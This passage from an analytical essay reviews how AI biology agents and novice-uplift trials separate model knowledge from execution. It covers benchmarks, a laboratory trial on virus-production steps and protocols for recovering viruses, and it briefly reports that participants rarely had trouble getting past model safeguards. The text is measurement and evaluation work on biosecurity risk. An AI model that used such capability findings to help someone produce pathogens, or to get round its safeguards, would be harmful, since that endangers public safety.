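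In the last row, "capable" must mean capable of carrying out instructions. A virologist who follows a model's advice might succeed by ignoring the bad parts. A careful technician from another field would be a better choice, although even a technician knows things about laboratories that an agent may not. Trials with novices come closer to the concern about misuse, but a novice might fail because of clumsiness, a badly worded question or bad advice. Harding and Sharadin note that a person may be able to do something with a model that the model can't do itself, and their account doesn't try to cover such cases.

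### Knowledge that appears only in action

A serious objection to the prediction about removing execution is that this can also remove some of the domain knowledge a task requires. Suppose an agent fails a data analysis because it doesn't notice that a file is corrupt. To make a written version, a tester might describe the strange values and ask what caused them. The model would then no longer have to run software or notice the strange values itself. If noticing them took biological knowledge, the model's score would rise because the written version required less of that knowledge, and the tester would wrongly conclude that trouble with execution had masked the model's competence.

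Ryle's account strengthens the objection. If knowing a rule consists partly in applying it at the right moment, a model that can explain every cause of contamination but never suspects it during an experiment lacks some knowledge of contamination. The same could be true of an agent that has broken into a machine as an ordinary user and doesn't think to look for a way to become an administrator. When a question asks for the next step after a break-in, the model doesn't have to recognize for itself that it's time to apply what it knows.

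One remedy is to write questions that require the model to notice problems itself. Testers could show the model the raw output of each step and ask only what it would do next, with nothing wrong in many of the cases. They could also let the model choose every step while a person or a program carried it out and returned the result, much as the human assistant did in the robot experiment by Liu and colleagues. Both designs remove most of the difficulty of operating tools but still test the model's decisions. If the model still did well, the objection would be much weaker. If it did well only when the question pointed to the problem, it would lack either domain judgement or a general habit of checking.

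Reminders could help testers distinguish a lack of domain knowledge from a failure to check results. After every step, testers could tell the agent to check whether the result is plausible, without saying what an implausible result looks like. If the agent then found the corrupt file, it knew enough biology to recognise the problem but had not looked for it unprompted. If it found the file only after reading what normal values look like, it lacked domain knowledge. Testers could also compare fields, since an agent that overlooks absurd results in familiar office data as often as in DNA sequences probably has a general weakness.

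Ryle might reply that a biologist who spots absurd results only when reminded isn't a very good biologist. That seems right, but it matters less for an inability argument, because a programmer who knows no biology could add the reminder to a scaffold. It makes sense to treat a failure that a general reminder fixes as masked competence, and one that needs a specific hint as missing knowledge.

The objection therefore undermines any conclusion that rests only on a better score in a written version. It applies much less to failures such as misnaming a plate, indenting a program wrongly or stopping before the first tool call, where the error is visible and has little to do with the science. It is strongest for long tasks with few instructions, where the agent must decide for itself what deserves attention. In those tasks, testers would need to count false alarms as well as missed problems, because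 an agent that called its results implausible after every reminder would catch every corrupt file without knowing any biology.

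## Experiments that separate knowledge from execution

A few experiments have tested predictions like these by changing only one part of a task. DISSECT, the benchmark in *Same Biology, Different Scores*, appears to be the first to do this for biology agents.

### Removing the code or the instruments

DISSECT's two matched pairs cover molecular biology and biosecurity reasoning. The models that did well in the text version but badly with code must have known the facts the text version asked for, so not knowing those facts can't explain their failures with code.

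The models' ranking also changed, so coding must have added more difficulty for some models than for others. A ranking of biology agents may therefore partly reflect programming ability.

Some of the fall may come from refusals that a tool interface triggered. There are also only two pairs, and more runs would make their scores more precise but wouldn't show whether other biology tasks behave the same way. There is some reason to think they don't, since code tools could make models do worse on reasoning-heavy tasks.

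Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on many more tasks in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. They built 37 tasks from real measurements in condensed-matter physics. (This is a different Cai from the one who led the ABLE study.) Software replaces the laboratory instruments and replays recorded data. The agent has to find the instruments, decide what to measure, collect the data and work out a result, such as the height of the atomic steps on a crystal surface. Ten combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task five times, and a language model graded the work.

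The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the lost marks, while errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36%. On these figures alone, the agents seem to operate the instruments competently but not know enough physics.

The team then gave nine of the ten combinations a clean set of reference data, with no instruments to operate. Analysis scores rose for all nine, by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale. The improvement closed about two thirds of the difference between the measurement and analysis scores. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.46 to 0.79, and GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest effort setting went from 0.44 to 0.81. The physics was the same, so the agents had known more of it than their first scores suggested.

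However, the second condition both shortened the session and replaced the agents' own data with better data. Even an agent that was good at analysis would have struggled if it had measured the wrong range, and choosing the range takes some knowledge of physics. Giving a fresh agent the data that the first agent had collected could separate these explanations. If the fresh agent did well, the long session was the problem; otherwise, the data probably were.

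Even with clean data, the best agents missed about a fifth of the analysis criteria. Cai, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a remaining weakness in scientific reasoning, which might include gaps in knowledge.

### Finding where an agent stops

Removing a whole measurement session eliminates many possible causes of failure at once. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed only one message to an agent working on a simulated computer network.

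Their main task is meant to test memory. The agent has to find a value, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The software generates a new value for each network. The team defined ten checkpoints and credited each one only if evidence for it appeared in what the agent saw. The third checkpoint is seeing the value. An agent that fails before then has had nothing to remember, so its failure isn't evidence of a bad memory.

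In the first 15 runs with each model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded five times. Poor memory can explain at most one of Flash's ten failures, because in the other nine it never saw the value it had to remember. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it saw the value.

The logs suggested a reason. In some failed runs, Flash kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been looking at the web services, where the value was. Shao and colleagues treated this as a guess and tested it with three versions of each run:

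- In the *rescue* version, the agent received a message that told it which services were web services and which was the login service. The message did not reveal the value, where to find it, any passwords or the later steps.
- In the *placebo* version, it received a message of the same length with no useful information.
- In the *baseline* version, it received no message.

Both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. The team generated 92 new networks and ran all three versions on each. It set the messages, the order of the runs and the main outcome in advance. Five placebo runs crashed because of a fault in the test software, which left 87 pairs of rescue and placebo runs.

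Flash saw the value in 83 of the 87 rescue runs and 57 of the 87 placebo runs. Both runs had the same outcome in 55 pairs. In the other 32 pairs, Flash saw the value only in the rescue run in 29 and only in the placebo run in three. If the message made no difference, these two results would be equally likely in each of the 32 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2.6 times in a million.

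The checkpoint makes it possible to split the success rate into two parts. An agent can't succeed without seeing the value, so

P(success) = P(reach) × P(success given reach)

where "reach" means getting to the third checkpoint. The table applies this to Flash and to the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, on which the team repeated the experiment without changing the messages.

| | Reached the checkpoint | Succeeded after reaching it | Succeeded overall |
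|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, placebo | 57/87 (65.5%) | 56/57 (98.2%) | 56/87 (64.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rescue | 83/87 (95.4%) | 82/83 (98.8%) | 82/87 (94.3%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, placebo | 90/91 (98.9%) | 40/90 (44.4%) | 40/91 (44.0%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rescue | 72/91 (79.1%) | 28/72 (38.9%) | 28/91 (30.8%) |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost all of the improvement came from reaching the checkpoint more often. If the message had raised only that rate and left the second factor at 98.2%, overall success would have been 93.7%, close to the actual 94.3%.

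The same message made Gemini 3.7 Flash reach the checkpoint less often, a statistically significant drop (p ≈ 0.00004). Its overall success rate also fell by 13 points, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). About nine of the 13 points came from reaching the checkpoint less often, and the rest came from failing more often after reaching it.

Gemini 3.7 Flash usually failed after it had seen the value. The checkpoints show only where it failed, so Shao and colleagues don't know why. It might have forgotten the value or got stuck on the other actions. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the rescue experiment on this model's later steps.

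The placebo may not have been neutral for the newer model either. The published totals imply that about a quarter of its baseline runs succeeded after reaching the checkpoint, compared with 44% of its placebo runs. The team compared rescue with placebo partly because any interruption can change what an agent does. Researchers who compared agents given a helpful hint only with uninterrupted agents might have credited the hint with an effect that any message would have had.

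### What the rescue message supplied

The rescue message worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could support either explanation of the gap, depending on what kind of information the message contained.

Which service is which can be taken as a fact about the situation, since it differs from one network to another and no textbook or written test would cover it. Similarly, a biologist who joins a new laboratory and doesn't know which freezer holds the enzymes isn't lacking biological knowledge. On this view, the result is good evidence of masked competence, because the agent could do the rest of the task almost every time and had only failed to collect a fact that was available to it. A programmer could fix this with a scaffold that automatically identifies and lists the services.

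But a trained security tester would identify each service before repeatedly trying to log in to one. The message made this skill unnecessary. If the agent lacked the skill, it failed for lack of knowledge, though only elementary knowledge. Someone would have to know the step was needed before building it into a scaffold.

The first view fits the numbers somewhat better. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the checkpoint in about two thirds of the placebo runs without being told anything useful, so it evidently could identify the right service but didn't do so reliably. An agent that lacked the skill should have failed nearly every time, unless it often found the web services by luck.

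Researchers could help determine whether an agent failed from lack of knowledge or poor execution by testing it with a general reminder and, separately, with a more specific hint. The reminder would be only to reconsider its approach if it was making no progress. The hint would be to identify each service before trying to use it, without giving the answer. If the hint worked and the reminder didn't, the agent lacked a piece of professional know-how.

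Neither view easily explains the reversal with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model nearly always finds the web services by itself, so telling it which ones they are should not make it do worse. The message must have had some other effect, perhaps drawing the model's attention to the wrong part of the task. A hint's failure to help an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent already had the information.

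### Better tools and error messages

An experiment can also have a tool take over part of the work. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes VirBench, a set of 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database, published by Anthropic. Each request lists its criteria, such as the host species, the collection dates and the minimum length, so the agents had to retrieve the right sequences but not decide which ones a study needed. The database's filters work properly only on its website, which is hard for software to use.

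Six agents searching for sequences on their own averaged between 16.9% and 91.3% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences when given the same request three times; the correct number was 266. Researchers then gave the agents gget virus, a tool they had developed to run these searches consistently. All six then scored above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. The weakest agent must have gained more than 70 percentage points, so most of the original difference between the agents had little to do with how well they understood the requests.

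Luebbert concludes that the agents often understood the task well enough to attempt it but had no reliable way to carry it out. This is the masked-competence explanation, and the size of the improvement supports it. However, the tool also contains knowledge, because its developers had to work out which filters the database can apply itself, which ones need a separate check, and where the information for that check is stored. The agents had trouble with such details, including data fields whose meaning depends on convention. A virologist who had never used the database might have had trouble with them too.

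Giving agents the same conventions in writing, without the tool, would show how much of the improvement came from knowledge. *Rules to Tools* (2026) made this kind of comparison in scientific programming, giving agents a set of scientific rules either as text or as checks they could run. Agents succeeded in 13 of 16 runs with the text and 15 of 16 with the checks. Results were equal on five of the eight tasks, better with the checks on two and better with the text on one. The sample is too small to show that the checks helped, and scores with the text were already so high that there was little room for improvement.

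Related evidence comes from chemistry and materials science, where *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* tested agents in molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The choice between two common types of scaffold made little difference, while the fit between the available tools and the task was critical. If testers try a second scaffold during elicitation and the agent still fails, they may conclude that it lacks the knowledge when in fact neither scaffold has a suitable tool.

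ABC-Bench's laboratory experiment succeeded in all three attempts, with a person passing error messages back to o4-mini-high. The person also told the model the contents of the wells and the starting DNA concentrations and gave it photographs of the robot's deck, but the model had to calculate the volumes itself.

The model learned no biology from the error messages, so the experiment is a cleaner test of masked competence than VirBench. The person did not rewrite the program or adjust the procedure once it was running.

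It is harder to say how much the messages helped. Liu and colleagues had better results in the laboratory than in their simulated tests, but the laboratory runs also used the photographs, the DNA kit's instructions and a different model of robot. The kit included a piece of DNA as a positive control, which should work if the user follows the procedure. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

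### When the agent already has the knowledge and the plan

If weak execution can hide knowledge, models should sometimes fail even when given everything they need to know. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests this with a task that requires no expertise. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the list provides the knowledge and the sequence of words provides the plan, the task tests only execution.

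All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps at which half its runs will still be free of errors is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives a horizon of 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time, 693 steps for one that is right 99.9% of the time, and 15 steps for one that is right about 95.5% of the time. A question-answering test would barely distinguish between these three models, although the longest horizon is more than 40 times the shortest.

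The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. The models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. Larger models handled long records better but were still affected by errors in them. Instructing a model to check its answers didn't completely solve the problem, while deleting the old answers reduced it. Some of the DeepRed agents that kept repeating a failed command may have been affected in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

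These results show that a model can have all the necessary knowledge and still fail, but they are less useful for explaining the failures of current agents. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Most leading agents in 2026 also reason before they act, so their failures on much shorter tasks probably have another cause, such as having to choose between many possible actions. The adding task has only one correct next step, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

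A model can work out what to do and still not do it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had small Gemma 2 models play a game in which each button gives a different average reward, so a player has to try enough buttons to find a good one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were "greedy", meaning that the model chose the best button it had tried so far. With ten buttons and 50 turns, even the largest model left about a third of the buttons untried.

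Trouble with tools can't explain the gap, because the model only has to name a button. Extra training that rewarded good choices narrowed the gap. But the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. A correct written argument may also be weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a model could have learned to write out the usual reasoning for this sort of game without that reasoning much affecting its next choice.

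More recent models also judge actions better than they carry them out. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday jobs such as issuing refunds, updating records and controlling smart-home devices. In some cases, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or deferred. In others, it had to collect the necessary evidence and then take exactly one action. Claude Opus 5, in its developer's scaffold, got 97.7% of the judgements right but completed only 60.3% of the single-action tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.5% and 52.7%.

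The two sets contain different cases, and a judgement among three options is easier to get right by luck, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the difference between the scores. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in much the same way in the memory task. Few of these jobs require specialist knowledge, so an agent that investigates poorly here probably has a general weakness, which is likely to affect its work in biology too.

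### Supplying the science instead

All these experiments make execution easier or remove everything else. The converse is to supply domain knowledge and leave the execution as it was.

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge from execution using tasks in which an agent has to repair or extend scientific software. Of the 119 tasks, 24 are in chemistry, the most of any field, and 13 are in biology. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved fewer than half of the tasks. For 91 tasks, the team could separate the scientific guidance from the rest of the material, and agents attempted these with and without it. The guidance included scientific principles, equations, diagnoses of the problem and suggested repair strategies. The software, working environment and hidden tests stayed the same.

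The guidance had opposite effects on two of the agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 15 of the 91 tasks (16.48%) without it and 21 (23.08%) with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 33 (36.26%) to 29 (31.87%). Xu and colleagues conclude that well-grounded information can help an agent narrow down the repair, while poorly matched guidance can fix its attention on the wrong idea. The rescue message might also have fixed Gemini 3.7 Flash's attention on the wrong idea.

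A net change of four or six tasks could easily be chance. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would show the observed gain of six if it solved 12 tasks only with the guidance and six others only without it. If the guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

If both effects are real, the weaker agent may have lacked some of the science, while the stronger one may have already known most of it and been distracted by the guidance. Even with the guidance, both agents failed more than two thirds of the tasks. This is evidence that a lack of knowledge alone does not explain the failures, and it agrees with the finding by Lee and colleagues that extra biological detail did not reliably help agents use protein-design tools.

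The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. In both conditions, each task also came with the definitions and constraints needed to understand it, so an agent that would have failed without them had already received some help. The guidance also wasn't tailored to the agents' mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that some failed repairs came from a lack of scientific knowledge, and others from a failure to apply a principle beyond the cases the agent had seen. Some agents may have needed facts that the guidance didn't contain.

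### A two-by-two design

To show how knowledge and execution combine, an experiment has to vary both. Testers would need four versions of the same task: one where the agent gets no help, one where it gets the relevant facts, one where a person or program carries out the steps it chooses and returns the results, and one where it gets both kinds of help.

None of these experiments has all four versions. DISSECT removes the code but doesn't supply facts, while SWE-bench Science supplies facts but always requires the agent to do the work. *BixBench3* (2026), a set of large computational biology tasks, specifies the tools, parameters and filtering rules and leaves agents to run the analysis, so a failure is unlikely to come from choosing the wrong method. But because this corresponds to the second version alone, the score doesn't show how much the instructions helped.

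The table gives invented success rates for three agents.

| | No help | Facts supplied | Execution supplied | Both supplied | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Agent B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 100% | +30 |
| Agent C | 20% | 70% | 60% | 80% | −30 |

The interaction is how much more the facts raise the success rate when the agent also has help with execution. It equals the sum of the first and last success rates minus the sum of the middle two. For Agent B, this is (20 + 100) − (40 + 50) = 30.

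Giving Agent A the facts adds 10 points and helping it with execution adds 40, whether or not it also gets the other kind of help. This makes its improvement easy to divide, and four fifths of it can reasonably be attributed to help with execution.

For Agent B, the share of the improvement credited to the facts depends on which help the testers give first. If they supply the facts first, the score rises by 20 points, and help with execution then adds 60, so the facts appear to account for a quarter of the total improvement. If they help with execution first, the score rises by 30 points, and the facts then add 50, which is more than 60% of the total. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because in some runs the agent needed both kinds of help to succeed. The testers could average the two shares, but the result would reflect a convention for dividing the improvement rather than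 a finding about the agent.

Agent C shows the opposite pattern: the two kinds of help partly replace each other. This could happen if the tool contained some of the missing facts, as gget virus does, or if an error message revealed them. The facts alone would have helped Agent C more than the tool alone, but testers who tried only the tool would see a 40-point improvement and might conclude that the agent already knew the facts.

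An interaction like Agent B's should be common. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent has adequate knowledge in a proportion k of runs and adequate execution in a proportion e, independently, and succeeds only when it has both. Its success rate is ke with no help, e with the facts, k with help on execution, and 1 with both. The interaction is then

1 − e − k + ke = (1 − k)(1 − e)

Agent B has k = 0.5 and e = 0.4, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30 points. The result is zero only if k or e is 1, meaning that one of the two problems never occurs. In this simple model, testers can cleanly separate the effects of the two problems only in that case.

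Ratios are more consistent than differences here because they don't depend on which help comes first. Giving Agent B the facts doubles its success rate, and helping it with execution multiplies the rate by 2.5, in either order. But this holds only if the two problems are independent and the help removes them completely. They are not independent if a long session makes an agent forget facts it knew at the start, as may have happened in the physics study.

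The design would also need some of the precautions that Shao and colleagues took. The version without extra facts should include a placebo of the same length, because guidance can distract an agent as well as inform it. Testers should also count refusals separately. Removing an agent's tools can stop it refusing, and the resulting improvement would look like the removal of an execution problem. This could matter a lot in biology, where refusals were common in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

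Interactions also take many runs to measure, because the uncertainty in all four success rates adds up. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 20 points, which is small enough to detect Agent B's interaction but not an interaction half that size. With ten runs, the number ABC-Bench used for each task, the margin could be as large as 62 points.

Human experts could take the same four versions. SecureBio found that biologists trailed the agents most consistently in coding, so help with execution might raise the biologists' scores more than the agents'. An agent could then score higher with help but rank lower among experts who had the same help.

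## Trials in which people use the models

An experiment can also have a person carry out the task while the model only answers questions and gives advice. If poor execution was hiding the model's knowledge in autonomous tasks, people who use the model should do better than people who don't. Success is easier to interpret than failure, because a novice may fail through clumsiness or a badly worded question even when the model has the knowledge.

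### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the results.

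The tasks imitated the steps virologists take to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and to produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. There was also a warm-up task on pipetting and a final one on measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

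Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 people with models (5.2%). The table also gives results for individual tasks and for the partial milestone that Hong and colleagues set in each.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
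| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

(In virus production, more people with models passed the final test than the milestone, because the two used different measurements.) None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059).

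### What nine completions can show

The difference in completion rates for the core tasks was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the models had no effect, because only nine people finished. If two more participants with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

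Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, choosing the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12.3% (an odds ratio of 2). With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

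A larger trial, with roughly 350 people in each group, would have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that a novice with AI models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort as one without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI models help is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

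The estimate is more useful as an upper limit. It is consistent with a moderate benefit from mid-2025 models, but a fivefold improvement in a typical laboratory task looks unlikely.

### Progress short of completion

Most participants stopped before finishing the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the last one of DNA assembly was completed by a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones, and the same people did all the tasks. A further analysis that took account of how far each person got put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

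The clearest benefit was in cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average than the internet group, and its successful members needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes one or two differences of this size more likely to appear by chance.

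In DNA assembly, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were only about as likely to request the correct materials.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger improvements when novices did biology on a computer. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, either with or without models. The models were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

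Participants had plenty of time. They could spend an hour and a half on each question in most of the written tests, six hours on a World Class Bio question, five hours on an ABC-Bench task, and up to 13 hours on a long virology design exercise.

Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The improvement was larger on the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Novices got credit for a question only if they judged every statement in it correctly. If each question had six independent statements, these scores would correspond to judging about 61% and 81% of single statements correctly.

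Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the comparison favours the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices could take three to six times as long.

More relevant to the gap is the comparison between the novices and the models they were using.

| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
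|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, whole test) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. A novice could have pasted the question into the best model and copied the answer, so people often got lower scores than the models could have achieved without them. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best on each test. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About half of the novices with models expressed uncertainty when they compared answers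 from different models, and a person who can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes discard the better one.

People using the models appeared to do better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. But only 18 questions came from that test, and a few participants found questions from it posted in full online.

The coding tasks come closest to the division of labour that would reveal masked competence, with a person running the programs and the model supplying the biology. On ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task, participants averaged 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them, while the biologists tested by Liu and colleagues averaged 0.33. This is the best evidence in either trial that a model's biological knowledge can lead to finished work when a person handles part of the execution.

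By contrast, both groups scored zero on the dual-use design task in the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 had averaged 0.39 on it when working as an agent, so a model of that generation had some of the ability, but the novices didn't benefit from it. Refusals may have contributed, because the models in this study kept their ordinary safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past these safeguards, but that figure depends on language models that labelled participants' notes. The same labelling recorded refusals for 22% of participants in the control condition, who weren't allowed to use a model.

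Models made no significant difference on the virology design exercise, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Both groups had received the published paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the exercise a test of interpreting a paper rather than finding the right literature. If so, much of the models' value elsewhere may have come from finding information quickly. The instructions for the last part also omitted something the models' marking scheme required, so this exercise is poor evidence about how people compare with models working alone.

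### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for virus recovery (producing infectious virus from genetic material). The institute also found that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may therefore have contributed little to their protocols beyond asking the model for them.

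A feasible protocol is only part of what someone needs to succeed in a laboratory:

P(success) = P(feasible protocol) × P(carrying it out, given a feasible protocol)

If a model raised the first factor fivefold and left the second unchanged, success would rise fivefold. The confidence interval for the core tasks in the laboratory trial has an upper limit of 2.62, so success evidently did not rise by that much there. One possible reason is that the internet group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which may have been enough to find a workable protocol without a model. The advantage in the first factor would then have shrunk over time.

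The second factor may also have fallen, because novices who need a model to find a good protocol are probably less capable than those who can find one unaided, and so may be worse at following it. The two studies also involved different viruses and different standards of success, and a protocol that looks feasible to a reader can still contain a mistake that ruins the experiment.

Comparing multiples can also mislead. Cell culture succeeded 55% of the time without models, so models could have raised its success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. On the odds scale that Zhang and colleagues used, the factor was about 1.8 for cell culture and 4.16 for the computer-based tests. The laboratory effect is still smaller, but the gap is narrower than "five times" against "no effect" suggests.

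### Poor questions, unskilled hands or wrong advice

The novices in the laboratory may not have got all the useful information the models could give. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose models could correctly answer many questions that novices using models got wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed culture is an obvious thing to ask about. The people with models had only four hours of training in using them, and their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

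Novices who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success in cell culture, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. This doesn't rule out poor elicitation, since people may ask more questions because they are in trouble, and a long conversation can consist of bad questions. But it suggests that encouraging novices to use the models more would not have been enough.

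Only part of the evidence supports the usual explanation for the difference between written tests and laboratory results, which is that novices lack physical skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. But novices did better at cell culture than at any other core task, even without models, though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it requires physical skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse.

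DNA assembly went much worse, and choosing the wrong DNA fragments is not a mistake in manual technique. Physical skill may have mattered more in virus production or in the later steps of DNA assembly. No group of novices worked from an expert's protocol without a model. Such a group would have shown how many people fail even with correct instructions.

The models' advice was often wrong. Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with DNA assembly, because the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, argues that tacit knowledge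 was not the only barrier, because models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them.

The model gave a wrong answer on a point of biology, even though it had no tools to operate and no laboratory work to do. This is the strongest evidence in these trials of a gap in the model's knowledge. An expert might have noticed the error, but a novice had little reason to doubt the answer.

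The Virology Capabilities Test excludes general molecular biology, so o3's lead over virologists was little evidence of whether it could advise on assembling plasmids. Some 2025 models had also beaten experts on CloningScenarios, which covers such work, but that test is multiple choice. In the laboratory, the model had to name the right fragments itself, and the novice had to know which details to give it.

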